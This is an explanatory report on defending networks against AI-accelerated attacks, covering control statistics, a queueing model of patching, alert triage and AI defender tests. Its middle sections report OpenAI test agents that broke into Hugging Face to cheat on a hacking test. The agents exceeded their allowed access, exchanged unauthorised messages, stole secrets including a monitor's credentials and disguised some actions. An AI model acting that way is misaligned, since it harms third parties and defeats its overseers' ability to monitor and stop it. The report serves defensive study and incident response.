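|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically enforced secure settings | 5.58 | 4% | 15% |
| Limits on local administrator rights | 2.92 | 65% | 56% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 18% | 18% |
| Security operations centre with alerting | 2.19 | 12% | 12% |
| Target of a week for patching high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 76% | 47% |

Secure settings have by far the highest ratio, and Marsh McLennan recommends them as a priority. But 96% of firms already had them, so the ratio depends on the few that didn't, which probably lacked many other controls too. Limits on administrator rights and faster patching offered more room for improvement. The percentages can't be added, because firms tend to adopt several controls together.

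Some results in the same data make little sense as cause and effect. A one-week target for patching critical flaws had a ratio of 1.57, lower than the same target for less severe flaws. Firms that required multi-factor authentication for administrators had slightly more claims than firms that didn't, with a ratio of 0.85. The ratio was 1.44 for firms that required it for remote access and critical systems as well.

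The broker's newer data still favour hardening. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) ranks network hardening first, followed by EDR and monitoring. Firms using phishing-resistant login were 9% less likely to be breached than those using ordinary multi-factor authentication. Firms that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. Such rehearsals mainly help after a break-in, but they may also reveal weaknesses in advance, or careful firms may simply be more likely to hold them. The share of firms with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89% between 2023 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Verizon's figures show that patching slowed in 2025, so many firms may be missing their targets.

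Insurance claims also support detection, as long as somebody acts on the alerts. About 60% of the At-Bay customers hit by Akira had leading EDR products. The only victims that avoided full encryption also had specialists monitoring their networks around the clock. None of the customers who bought this monitoring from At-Bay made an Akira claim in 2025. At-Bay doesn't say how many customers bought it, so it is hard to tell how many claims they would have made without the monitoring.

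### Using AI to find one's own weaknesses

Defenders can also use AI to look for weak settings before attackers find them. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of the institute's own research platform. The team worked on a separate test copy that had the same defences as the live system but no real data. They assumed an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or credentials.

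AISI tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In the second, an agent explored the running system by itself. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action.

The second and third methods both uncovered a mistake in how the platform separated its users. Exploiting it took five independent steps and gave an ordinary user access to other people's work, without any action by the victim. One model found the route for less than £150 in processing costs, out of less than £1,000 for the whole project. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the mistake.

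An attacker with the same starting access could presumably have run a similar search for a similar price. AISI had the advantage of searching first, and its engineers could check the findings against the source code. The platform's monitoring would have given only partial protection, because a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity and a more advanced one detected some of its more aggressive behaviour.

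The processing bill leaves out most of the cost, which is engineers' time. Source-code review was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical", but many described problems that were minor, impossible to exploit or already dealt with elsewhere. Experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method took the most human time. Other organisations have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Center for Internet Security says reports of flaws are growing faster than anyone can handle, and that some programmes that pay for them have closed as a result, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. A defender that searches with AI therefore also needs enough engineers to check the results and fix the flaws before an attacker finds them.

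## A mathematical model of the race between patching and attack

A team that finds flaws faster than it can fix them builds up a queue of unpatched flaws. Attackers can exploit these as well as the flaws the team hasn't found yet. The model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) gives a formula for how many times attackers will exploit an average flaw before its owner patches it. The formula lets readers compare the effects of having fewer flaws, finding them sooner and patching them faster.

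### One flaw from creation to patch

New flaws appear at random, at an average rate γ. The defenders take a random time to discover each one, 1/δ on average. Discovered flaws join a queue, and the team patches them one at a time in order of discovery. Patching a flaw takes 1/μ on average, but flaws also wait behind others, so the average time from discovery to patch is 1/(μ − γ). The difference μ − γ is the team's spare capacity. A team that can patch five flaws a month and receives two has a spare capacity of three a month, so a discovered flaw spends about ten days in the queue on average, including six days of patching. If γ reaches μ, the queue grows without limit.

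Meanwhile, attackers arrive independently at each unpatched flaw at rate λ₀. Each attacker also draws in others at rate λ, which could happen if attackers share or sell a working exploit. Each attacker exploits the flaw at rate θ and then leaves, so the net growth rate per attacker is κ = λ − θ.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example, per month |
|---|---|---|
| γ | New vulnerabilities | 2 |
| δ | Rate at which defenders discover each vulnerability | 2 |
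| μ | Vulnerabilities the team can patch | 5 |
| λ₀ | Attackers who arrive independently at each vulnerability | 0.1 |
| λ | New attackers drawn in by each active attacker | 1.5 |
| θ | Rate at which each attacker exploits the vulnerability and leaves | 0.5 |
| κ = λ − θ | Net growth rate of the attackers | 1 |

At time t after a flaw appears, the expected number of active attackers is

n(t) = λ₀(e^(κt) − 1) / κ

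Multiplying this by θ gives the expected rate of exploitation at that moment. Cosandal and colleagues add up this rate over the flaw's lifetime and average the total over all possible lifetimes. With c standing for the spare capacity μ − γ, their result for the expected number of exploits per vulnerability, D, simplifies to

D = θλ₀ × [c² + cδ + δ² − κ(c + δ)] / [cδ(c − κ)(δ − κ)]

In the example, c is 3, the fraction is 14/12 and θλ₀ is 0.05, so D is about 0.058. With two new vulnerabilities a month, the company can expect about 0.117 exploits a month, or one every eight or nine months.

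The formula holds only if c and δ are both larger than κ. As either falls towards κ, the denominator approaches zero and the expected number of exploits grows without limit. If either is at or below κ, the expected number is infinite. Defenders therefore need both to discover flaws faster than the attackers multiply and to have enough spare patching capacity, because a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

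The team eventually patches every flaw, so each one suffers a finite number of exploits, but rare flaws that survive for a very long time can still make the average infinite. If discovery is the slower step, the share of flaws that survive to time t shrinks roughly as e^(−δt), while the expected number of attackers on each surviving flaw grows roughly as e^(κt). When κ exceeds δ, attackers multiply faster than the surviving flaws disappear, so each extra month of possible lifetime adds more to the average than the month before.

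### Fewer flaws, faster discovery or faster patching

Changing one rate at a time in the example gives these results:

| Change | Exploits per vulnerability | Exploits per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.117 |
| Faster patching: μ from 5 to 6 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| Faster discovery: δ from 2 to 3 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| Fewer new flaws: γ from 2 to 1 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

Cosandal and colleagues use "attack surface" to mean the set of currently unpatched flaws. Treating γ as a measure of everything an attacker can reach goes beyond their paper, but it is a reasonable interpretation, because a company that closes half of its services should have roughly half as many new flaws if the services are similar.

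On this reading, reducing the attack surface helps in two ways. Cutting γ by one creates the same spare capacity as raising μ by one, so each remaining flaw is exploited fewer times, and it also halves the number of flaws. The table doesn't show which change is the best value, because closing half of a company's services may cost far more or far less than hiring another engineer.

Once κ reaches δ, no cut in γ can make the average finite, because γ does not affect how soon defenders discover a flaw. The cut would still help the company by halving the number of flaws attackers could use, but the average would not reflect this because it is infinite with or without the cut.

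For a fixed total of δ + μ, Cosandal and colleagues prove that it is best to set δ equal to μ − γ. This makes very long lifetimes as unlikely as the total allows. In the example the total is seven, so the best split is a δ of 2.5 and a μ of 4.5. This split lowers the expected number of exploits from 0.117 to 0.098 a month. It also lets the defenders withstand any κ below 2.5, whereas the original split fails at 2.

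The proof holds for any pattern of attacker growth that doesn't affect how long flaws last. But it assumes that a unit of discovery costs the same as a unit of patching. A company with cheap scanners and expensive engineers would need to split its spending between the two differently.

### When AI speeds up both sides

Cosandal and colleagues also show that equal AI gains for attackers and defenders can push a system over the threshold. Their starting values are γ = 0.8, μ = 1, δ = 0.25, λ = λ₀ = 0.4 and θ = 0.25, with no particular unit of time. They then suppose that AI doubles the attackers' λ and λ₀ and the defenders' δ and μ, and they keep γ and θ fixed to isolate these effects.

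With γ unchanged, doubling μ raises the spare capacity sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2. But with θ unchanged, doubling λ raises κ from 0.15 to 0.55, which is more than the doubled discovery rate of 0.5. The first two rows below are the paper's cases, and the other two apply its formula to different assumptions about what AI speeds up.

| What AI doubles | κ | δ | μ − γ | Exploits per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
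| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 34 |
| λ, λ₀, δ and μ | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Infinite |
| λ, λ₀, δ, μ and θ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Every rate, including γ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 34 |

The result therefore depends heavily on what stays fixed. If AI also doubles the speed at which attackers carry out exploits, the average falls to 6.6 instead of becoming infinite. Cosandal and colleagues note that a higher θ can reduce the number of exploits, because attackers in the model leave after one exploit and faster attackers have less time to draw in others. Real AI agents don't have to leave. The PaperCut agents kept using the same flaws against new victims, so doubling θ probably understates the danger of faster agents.

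If AI doubles every rate, the number of exploits per flaw stays the same, but twice as many flaws appear, so the number of exploits per month doubles. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that shares two authors with this one, presents a model with the same property. Speeding up attack, defence and the arrival of flaws fourfold in that model left the typical number of unpatched flaws unchanged but raised exploits from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time.

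The doubling that makes the average number of exploits infinite also makes the typical flaw less dangerous, although the rare flaw that defenders overlook for a long time becomes much more dangerous. In the starting case, the average flaw lasts 9 units of time, and a flaw that lasts exactly that long has an expected 6.7 exploits. After the doubling, the average lifetime is 2.8 units, and a flaw that lasts that long has an expected 1.4 exploits.

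### How well the assumptions hold

Cosandal and colleagues assume that discovery and patching times follow exponential distributions, in which very long delays are extremely rare. Long delays are more common in real patching, as Verizon's figures suggest. Yun and colleagues studied more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software and found that an exponential distribution fitted the patching times badly because it gave too few long delays. They estimate that the tail of the distribution follows a power law. If that holds for arbitrarily long delays, any positive κ gives an infinite average, however quickly the team patches a typical flaw, because exponential growth eventually outpaces any power-law decline.

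The model is also too pessimistic in assuming that a flaw's lifetime doesn't depend on how many attackers are using it. Under that assumption, a flaw under attack by thousands gets no priority. In practice, heavy exploitation attracts attention, and organisations patch those flaws first. CISA's three-day deadline, for example, applies only to flaws that attackers have already used. Defenders are therefore most likely to interrupt the extreme cases that make the average infinite.

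Attackers may also not attract one another strongly enough for κ to be positive. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) analysed 2,528 publicly reported attacks from 2021 and estimated that each set off 0.61 others on average. The estimate fell to 0.36 when the analysis allowed for newly published vulnerabilities, which can prompt many attackers to act at once. The corresponding ratio in Cosandal and colleagues' model is λ/θ, which must be above 1 for κ to be positive. It is 3 in the monthly example and 1.6 in their starting case.

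If κ is negative and μ exceeds γ, the average is finite for any discovery rate. However, the 2021 data cover attacks of every kind and predate today's AI agents. Attacks on one newly announced flaw could multiply much faster for a few weeks.

Cosandal and colleagues' second model allows for such a temporary surge. The first attacker finds the flaw at a random moment, and the rate at which each attacker draws in others then fades as λe^(−βs), where s is the time since that moment and β sets how quickly interest fades. If the flaw stays unpatched, the expected number of attackers is

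n(s) = exp[(λ/β)(1 − e^(−βs)) − θs]

This number can rise at first, but attackers eventually leave faster than new ones arrive. The expected number of exploits is therefore finite whenever the patching queue is stable. Suppose interest in the monthly example halves every month, which makes β about 0.69, and the first attacker arrives at the same rate as before, 0.1. The expected number of exploits per vulnerability is then 0.036, compared with 0.058 in the first model. If λ rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the first model gives an infinite expected number and the second gives 0.060. The first model's threshold therefore depends on its assumption that attackers' interest grows for as long as the flaw exists.

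Attacks on Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, fit neither pattern well. In *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) recorded attempts against 209 unused internet addresses in India from December 2021 to October 2025. The number of distinct sources grew at a roughly constant rate, from 48 on the first day to 5,404, which looks more like sources arriving independently than like contagion. Attempts peaked in 2023, more than a year after the flaw became public, and 2025 had the second-highest count. Six addresses made about 95% of the 2023 attempts, so a few persistent attackers can matter more than the total number of attackers. The study covers only one flaw, observed from one place.

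Neither model includes the moment when a flaw becomes public. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 18 zero-days in which the volume of attacks rose up to 100,000-fold after disclosure. This complicates the advice that software makers should find flaws faster, because attackers can learn where to look from a published fix.

### Can defenders find flaws too fast?

In Cosandal and colleagues' model, faster discovery always helps, because the same number of flaws reaches the queue in the long run, only sooner. By contrast, Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, concludes that AI can find flaws faster than an organisation can fix them, and that the growing backlog then makes its systems easier to compromise. The conclusions differ partly because only known, unpatched flaws add to the danger in Faghani's model, whereas attackers in Cosandal and colleagues'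 model can also use flaws the defenders haven't found. However, Faghani accounts for the sudden burst of work when AI uncovers flaws that have built up over years, which the other model leaves out.

Evidence from software makers is mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that these firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, compared with Chinese firms that had no access. They fixed flaws reported by an outside programme as quickly as before. Mosk detected no change in the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploited, but the data can rule out only a large change.

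But a backlog of undisclosed flaws may have built up. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them, whereas Mosk estimates that access added only about 470 disclosures a month. Mosk also couldn't observe when users installed the fixes.

### What the model leaves out

The defenders in Cosandal and colleagues' model look for flaws but not intruders. They can't detect an exploit, remove an attacker or limit the damage, so every exploit counts the same, whether it gives the attacker one isolated machine or control of the whole network.

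They can't hide a service either. Concealment would probably reduce both the number of attackers who arrive independently and the number whom others draw in. As a pure illustration, halving λ₀ and λ in the monthly example would cut the expected number of exploits from 0.117 to 0.031 a month, a bigger improvement than any single change in the earlier table.

The rates are also hard to estimate. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) shows how to estimate an organisation's patching capacity from the dates on which it discovered and patched flaws. A defender can therefore estimate μ from its own records, but not how quickly attackers multiply, so it can't tell from those records how close κ is to the threshold.

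Faghani does model containment and segmentation, using a simulated network of 260 systems. An outbreak dies out if defenders isolate compromised systems faster than the intrusion spreads to new ones, and segmentation slows the spread. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, where AI had made discovery eight times faster, a measure of the outbreak's size was 0.84 without extra defences. Segmentation that weakened the connections between systems by 60% lowered it to 0.79, doubling the patching capacity lowered it to 0.59, and doing both lowered it to 0.55. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says segmentation can reduce the spread more than faster patching in such networks. The simulation varied only patching and segmentation, so it doesn't measure the effect of faster containment.

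## Detecting an AI intruder and stopping it in time

Some intruders will get past any set of patches and closed ports, so defenders also have to find them and cut them off. This takes four steps. Software records network activity, some records trigger an alert, somebody decides whether the alert is real, and the defender contains the intruder. In Schwartau's formula, the first two steps make up D, the time to detect, and the last two make up R, the time to react.

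| Step | Where the time goes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Logs reach the central system late, or only when somebody fetches them | The device keeps no useful record |
| Alert | The software waits for enough suspicious events | A high threshold misses attacks, and a low one floods the analysts |
| Decide | The alert waits in a queue, then an analyst investigates | The analyst dismisses a real attack |
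| Contain | Responders look for someone with authority, and for every affected machine and account | The intruder keeps a way in, or innocent users lose access |

### From a log entry to a blocked intruder

Recording takes seconds if software on each machine sends records to a central system as events happen. The step fails on devices that record little, such as the network appliances where the BRICKSTORM spies stayed for more than a year on average.

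Alerts come from rules that describe known attacks or from software that looks for departures from normal behaviour. Both produce false alarms because administrators, backup programs and authorised security tests, like intruders, log in to many machines or copy large amounts of data. Real intrusions are also rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags harmless activity. At a company with 10,000 machines, a detector that checks each one daily and wrongly flags one in a thousand raises about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If the company suffers one intrusion a year and the detector catches it, only about one alert in 3,650 is real.

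An analyst therefore has to investigate before acting. Vectra AI's *What the Hugging Face Incident Teaches Us About Behavioral Detection* lists the manual work: inspect the machine, look up the account, search other tools and logs, build a timeline, establish how far the problem extends and choose a response. Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach* estimates that one analyst can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts in a shift, which works out to 16 to 24 minutes per alert over eight hours. An analyst working alone would need about three to four hours to clear ten waiting alerts. Both companies sell AI that does this work, so they have an interest in making people look slow.

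Containment can take even longer. It needs someone with the authority to interrupt other people's work, and that person may be asleep. Responders also have to find every machine and account the intruder controls, because one missed login can let it back in. Rob Lee, writing for the training organisation SANS, points out that most response procedures rely on the attacker pausing between the stages of an attack. AI agents can go from one stage to the next without a pause.

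### How Hugging Face found its intruder

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had turned off some of their safeguards. The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Both companies later published timelines, so readers can compare what each knew and when it acted.

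| Date (UTC) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | – | Alert about earlier agent activity; the test continues |
| 5 July | – | Second alert; staff take the affected system offline |
| 7 July | – | Hacking tests resume |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract data from a production system | – |
| 13 July | Staff cut off the agents' access | – |
| 16 July | Company announces the intrusion | – |
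| 19 July, 12:03 | – | Alert about agents in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | Company confirms that it has already replaced two stolen credentials | Staff contain the agents and connect them to Hugging Face |

Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July (company summary, reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face wrote in its report that most of these actions failed and "went nowhere" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face, and that the company later corrected its report to make this distinction.

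The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that defenders had the most to look at on Saturday 11 July, when the agents carried out 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute on average. The agents had carried out 4,914 actions in total on 9 and 10 July, before they reached Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's monitoring uses language models to sort real signals from everyday noise. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with flagging the compromise by connecting separate signals. But Anzenna, a security vendor that quotes the company's technical report, says the system didn't rate the resulting alert as serious enough to page the staff on call, which delayed the company's response. noze says instead that nobody connected the signals while the attack was under way. Anzenna's account fits better with Hugging Face's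 disclosure.

Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, explains in the same SANS article that the agents' earlier probes were individually too weak to trigger an escalation. The signals became convincing only in combination, and even then the alert didn't reach a person quickly enough. Hugging Face hasn't published when the combined signal appeared, so the two and a half days can't be divided into detection time and reaction time. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

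AI helped more clearly with the investigation. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says they did in hours what would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked much of the work because it involved real attack data. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Hugging Face says this approach let it "match the adversary's speed", but that applies to reconstructing the attack. Cutting off the attacking agents' access had taken more than two days.

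Existing controls limited the damage during that time. Dubach reports that they denied 84 attempts to use stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents did read one store containing 136 keys. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agents ran every destructive cloud command as a simulation. An extortionist with the same access could have done far more harm in two and a half days.

### Why OpenAI's earlier alerts did not stop the agents

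OpenAI had warnings two weeks before the intrusion. Agents in a hacking test took administrator control of an internal system on 26 June, and a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity the next day. Responders traced it to the test, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents used their access until the system failed late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, about eight days after the first, responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

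The decision on 27 June is easier to understand because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking. Most alerts about such a test will therefore have a harmless explanation, but that also makes it harder to recognise when agents have gone beyond the test. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Restarting the tests on 7 July may have mattered more than letting the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI had repaired the flaw the agents used in June, but the agents found another. They had also been exchanging messages without permission, and the managers responsible for incident response hadn't grasped how significant this was. Stopping the run on 27 June would have limited the June compromise, but it might not have prevented the July attack if OpenAI had later restarted the tests under similar conditions.

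OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, more than eight days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. It concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff had no evidence at the time that this was connected to Hugging Face. Two hours and 40 minutes later, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Early on 20 July, roughly half a day after the alert, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

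OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack almost by accident. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all workloads using the main model's family by 23 July, but it found and stopped another on 29 July.

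OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring uses AI to examine a model's reasoning and actions, so the claim is plausible. But an alert on 10 July would have achieved little if responders had again decided to let the run continue.

OpenAI's new procedure also addresses that decision. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour being detected. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, uncertainty about a serious alert is a reason to stop. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

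### Which response would beat the PaperCut agents

The PaperCut agents took between five and 144 minutes to become domain administrator at the 12 victims where they succeeded. These times can serve as P in Schwartau's condition, so a defender wins if D + R is shorter. The table compares three possible responses with the fastest takeover, the slowest, and the seven-minute takeover of a US high school. "Next morning" assumes the agents break in at 6pm and staff act at 9am.

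| D + R | Against 5 minutes | Against 7 minutes | Against 144 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, automatic | 4 minutes to spare | 6 minutes to spare | 143 minutes to spare |
| 30 minutes, staffed | 25 minutes late | 23 minutes late | 114 minutes to spare |
| 15 hours, next morning | 14 hours 55 minutes late | 14 hours 53 minutes late | 12 hours 36 minutes late |

Only the one-minute response would have come before the takeover in every case. GreyNoise hasn't published all 12 takeover times, but at least two were under 30 minutes and at least one was longer, so a 30-minute response would have been fast enough for between one and ten of the 12 victims.

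Whether a response the next morning comes in time depends on when the agents break in. If they broke in at 7:30am and staff contained them at 9am, the response would take 90 minutes, which is faster than the slowest takeover. But the main campaign began at 08:30 UTC, or 4:30am in New York. If the agents had broken in there in the first minutes, staff who acted at 8am would have been more than an hour too late to stop even the slowest takeover.

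A slow response could still have helped most victims, because the agents hadn't become domain administrator at the other 428 servers when GreyNoise last observed them. Owners who responded the next day could often have prevented a takeover, but they would have been too late to stop much of the password theft, since the agents began collecting credentials within a minute of launching the campaign. Even an automatic response in one minute might only interrupt this theft, so the owner would also have to revoke any credentials already taken.

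Hugging Face had more time to respond. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents took 4 hours 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of a production machine. A response within 30 minutes of that foothold, or even within four hours, would have come before they had full control. The company needed someone to see the alert on a Saturday and act on it, which is much easier than containing an attack automatically within a minute.

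Published response times don't show that defenders can reliably achieve the one-minute figure:

| Organisation | What the figure covers | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelliway | Detection by an automated service | Under 1 minute on average | Seller's claim |
| DIVD | Detection, first response, containment | 19 minutes, then 19 hours, then 9 hours | One incident |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Alert to initial containment | Roughly half a day | One incident |
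| OpenAI's new procedure | Notification, then a decision | Up to 30 minutes for each | Target |

Intelliway's figure covers only detection, and the company sells the service. Blackpoint, which sells managed response, doesn't say how quickly it contained the PaperCut attack it stopped. To compare such services, a buyer would need the time from first access to containment and the number of false alarms and missed attacks. A short average detection time means less if the service then takes hours to isolate a machine, or if the average leaves out attacks the service never noticed.

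### What a wrong automatic shutdown costs

Software could isolate every suspicious machine immediately, but most alerts are false. Isolating an uncompromised laptop may stop one employee from working for half a day. Isolating a domain controller can prevent a whole company from logging in, and disconnecting a hospital system could endanger patients. If attackers learn what triggers the shutdown, they can set off false alarms to disrupt the organisation.

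Let p be the chance that an alert is real, C the cost of isolating an innocent system, and L the extra loss if a real intruder stays connected until a person responds. Automatic isolation is worthwhile on average when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + L)

Suppose L is £200,000. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs £200, automatic isolation is worthwhile when at least about one alert in a thousand is real. If wrongly disconnecting a payment system costs £100,000, at least one alert in three must be real.

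The detector in the earlier example isn't accurate enough to justify isolating either the laptop or the payment system automatically, because only about one in 3,650 of its alerts is real. If the system acted only when a second, independent detector with the same error rate also raised an alert, false alarms would fall from 3,650 a year to about four. If each detector catches 99% of real intrusions, the pair catches 98%, and about one joint alert in five is real. That justifies isolating the laptop automatically, but not the payment system. The gain would probably be smaller in practice because real detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, an unusual software update may trigger both.

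Automatic shutdown is more worthwhile against faster attackers because they can do more damage while the defender waits for an analyst. A half-hour wait matters little if an intruder needs a week to do serious damage, but if an agent can take over the network in five minutes, the defender may lose most of what they were trying to protect. It then makes sense to accept more false shutdowns, especially on systems that can be interrupted with little disruption.

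Interrupting a hacking test causes relatively little disruption. Pausing OpenAI's run on 27 June would have delayed research and wasted some computing time, but no customer depended on it. The agents could have done much more harm than a pause, so even a modest chance that they had gone beyond the test would have justified one. OpenAI's new procedure is consistent with this reasoning. A company with a payment system would have more reason to start with a limited measure, such as requiring users to log in again or blocking access to stored passwords, while an analyst investigates.

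SANS reports that the post-mortem recommends authorising someone in advance to shut agents down. This can save time while keeping a person in the decision, because nobody has to find a senior manager at night, but the authorised person still has to be awake and willing to use that authority. Automatic containment can also fail because of people, as when the British Library's staff unblocked the account that its monitoring system had blocked.

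### Whether noisy attackers are easier to catch

AI agents make many failed attempts, and each one gives defenders a chance to notice them. A person who wants to stay hidden may try a few promising routes, but an agent can try thousands with little effort. Some failures are strong evidence of an attack, because few legitimate programs would repeatedly ask for credentials they aren't allowed to use. The 84 operations that Hugging Face's controls denied could therefore have been useful warnings. Hardening and detection support each other, because a control that refuses a request can also record it.

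The same volume makes it harder to work out what is happening. According to Anzenna, Hugging Face had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. The company hasn't published how many alerts this produced. From 11 to 13 July the agents carried out about 12,700 actions, not all of which Hugging Face could see. If only one in a hundred had raised an alert, one analyst would have needed four to six shifts to fully investigate all 127.

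Even investigators with unusually good access couldn't read everything. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI and received the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to read them. The researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. Most victims would have far less money and no access to the attackers' reasoning.

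Some of the evidence can also mislead. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised their actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. SANS reports that test code left by the agents at Hugging Face looked so much like real malware that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Responders couldn't safely assume that a suspicious file was harmless.

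Recording an action doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognise it. According to noze, a first automated search of Hugging Face's logs found only about a quarter of the exposed secrets that investigators later recovered, although the rest were already in the logs. Anzenna recommends looking for unusual behaviour, such as a credential used from an unexpected place, instead of relying on the contents of each message.

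How noisy an attack appears also depends on how much of it the defender can see. Hugging Face faced a long attack on one organisation, while the PaperCut agents spread their work over hundreds of victims, so each owner saw only a small part of it. A school had little time to gather evidence from failed attempts when the agents broke into its server with a prepared exploit and took over its network seven minutes later. A company that monitors many schools could have noticed the same activity at several of them and warned the rest.

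Network appliances weaken the argument further, because an agent's failed attempts don't help defenders if the device doesn't record them. Owners can send appliance logs to a separate system, where they can be kept longer and are harder for an intruder to erase. They can also monitor the traffic around the appliance, though this may show only that it contacted an unusual machine, not what the intruder did on the appliance. If neither source gives enough warning, better triage of alerts won't help, and the owner has more reason to hide or replace the appliance.

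## Tests of AI defenders and decoys against AI attackers

The AI Security Institute's ranges had no defenders, so they can't show how AI attackers fare against active opposition. Three studies from 2026 tested automated defenders against an automated attacker on test networks. Other researchers planted decoys, such as false servers and passwords, to see whether AI agents would fall for them. An AI defender can harden machines as well as watch them, so its success isn't by itself evidence that either kind of defence is better.

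### Where to place a defender agent

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, compared an AI attacker's results on the same networks with and without an AI defender. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, which builds such agents, and others for CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the test networks.

The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average. It received a starting address and had to discover the rest. The defender had administrator passwords and, on the two CYBER RANGES networks, full maps and access to the monitoring tools.

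Without a defender, the attacker succeeded on every platform. Its lowest result was on eight networks from MHBench, an open-source test platform, where it captured 67 of 164 "flags" (41%). Flags are hidden files that prove an intruder reached a machine. The attacker took about half the flags on a 15-machine training network and gained control of both CYBER RANGES networks.

The researchers then tried three ways of placing defenders on two MHBench networks, in sessions of 60 minutes:

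| Placement | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines | Cost per session with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | – |
| One agent, on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 | $2 to $10 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 | $11 and $63 |
| One central agent with access to every machine | 0 | 0 | $3 and $1 |

A defending agent on a single machine achieved little because the attacker could use other machines with the same flaw. Its best result on the larger network came partly by accident, when it blocked all traffic to its own web server, including its own connection, and so kept the attacker from reaching two flags.

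The central agent won mainly by hardening the network quickly. On the smaller network, it secured all six machines within three minutes, whereas the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag with no defender present. On the larger network, the defenders blocked incoming connections so broadly that the attacker couldn't reach any server. The paper doesn't report whether legitimate users still could, so the defenders may have succeeded partly by making the network unusable.

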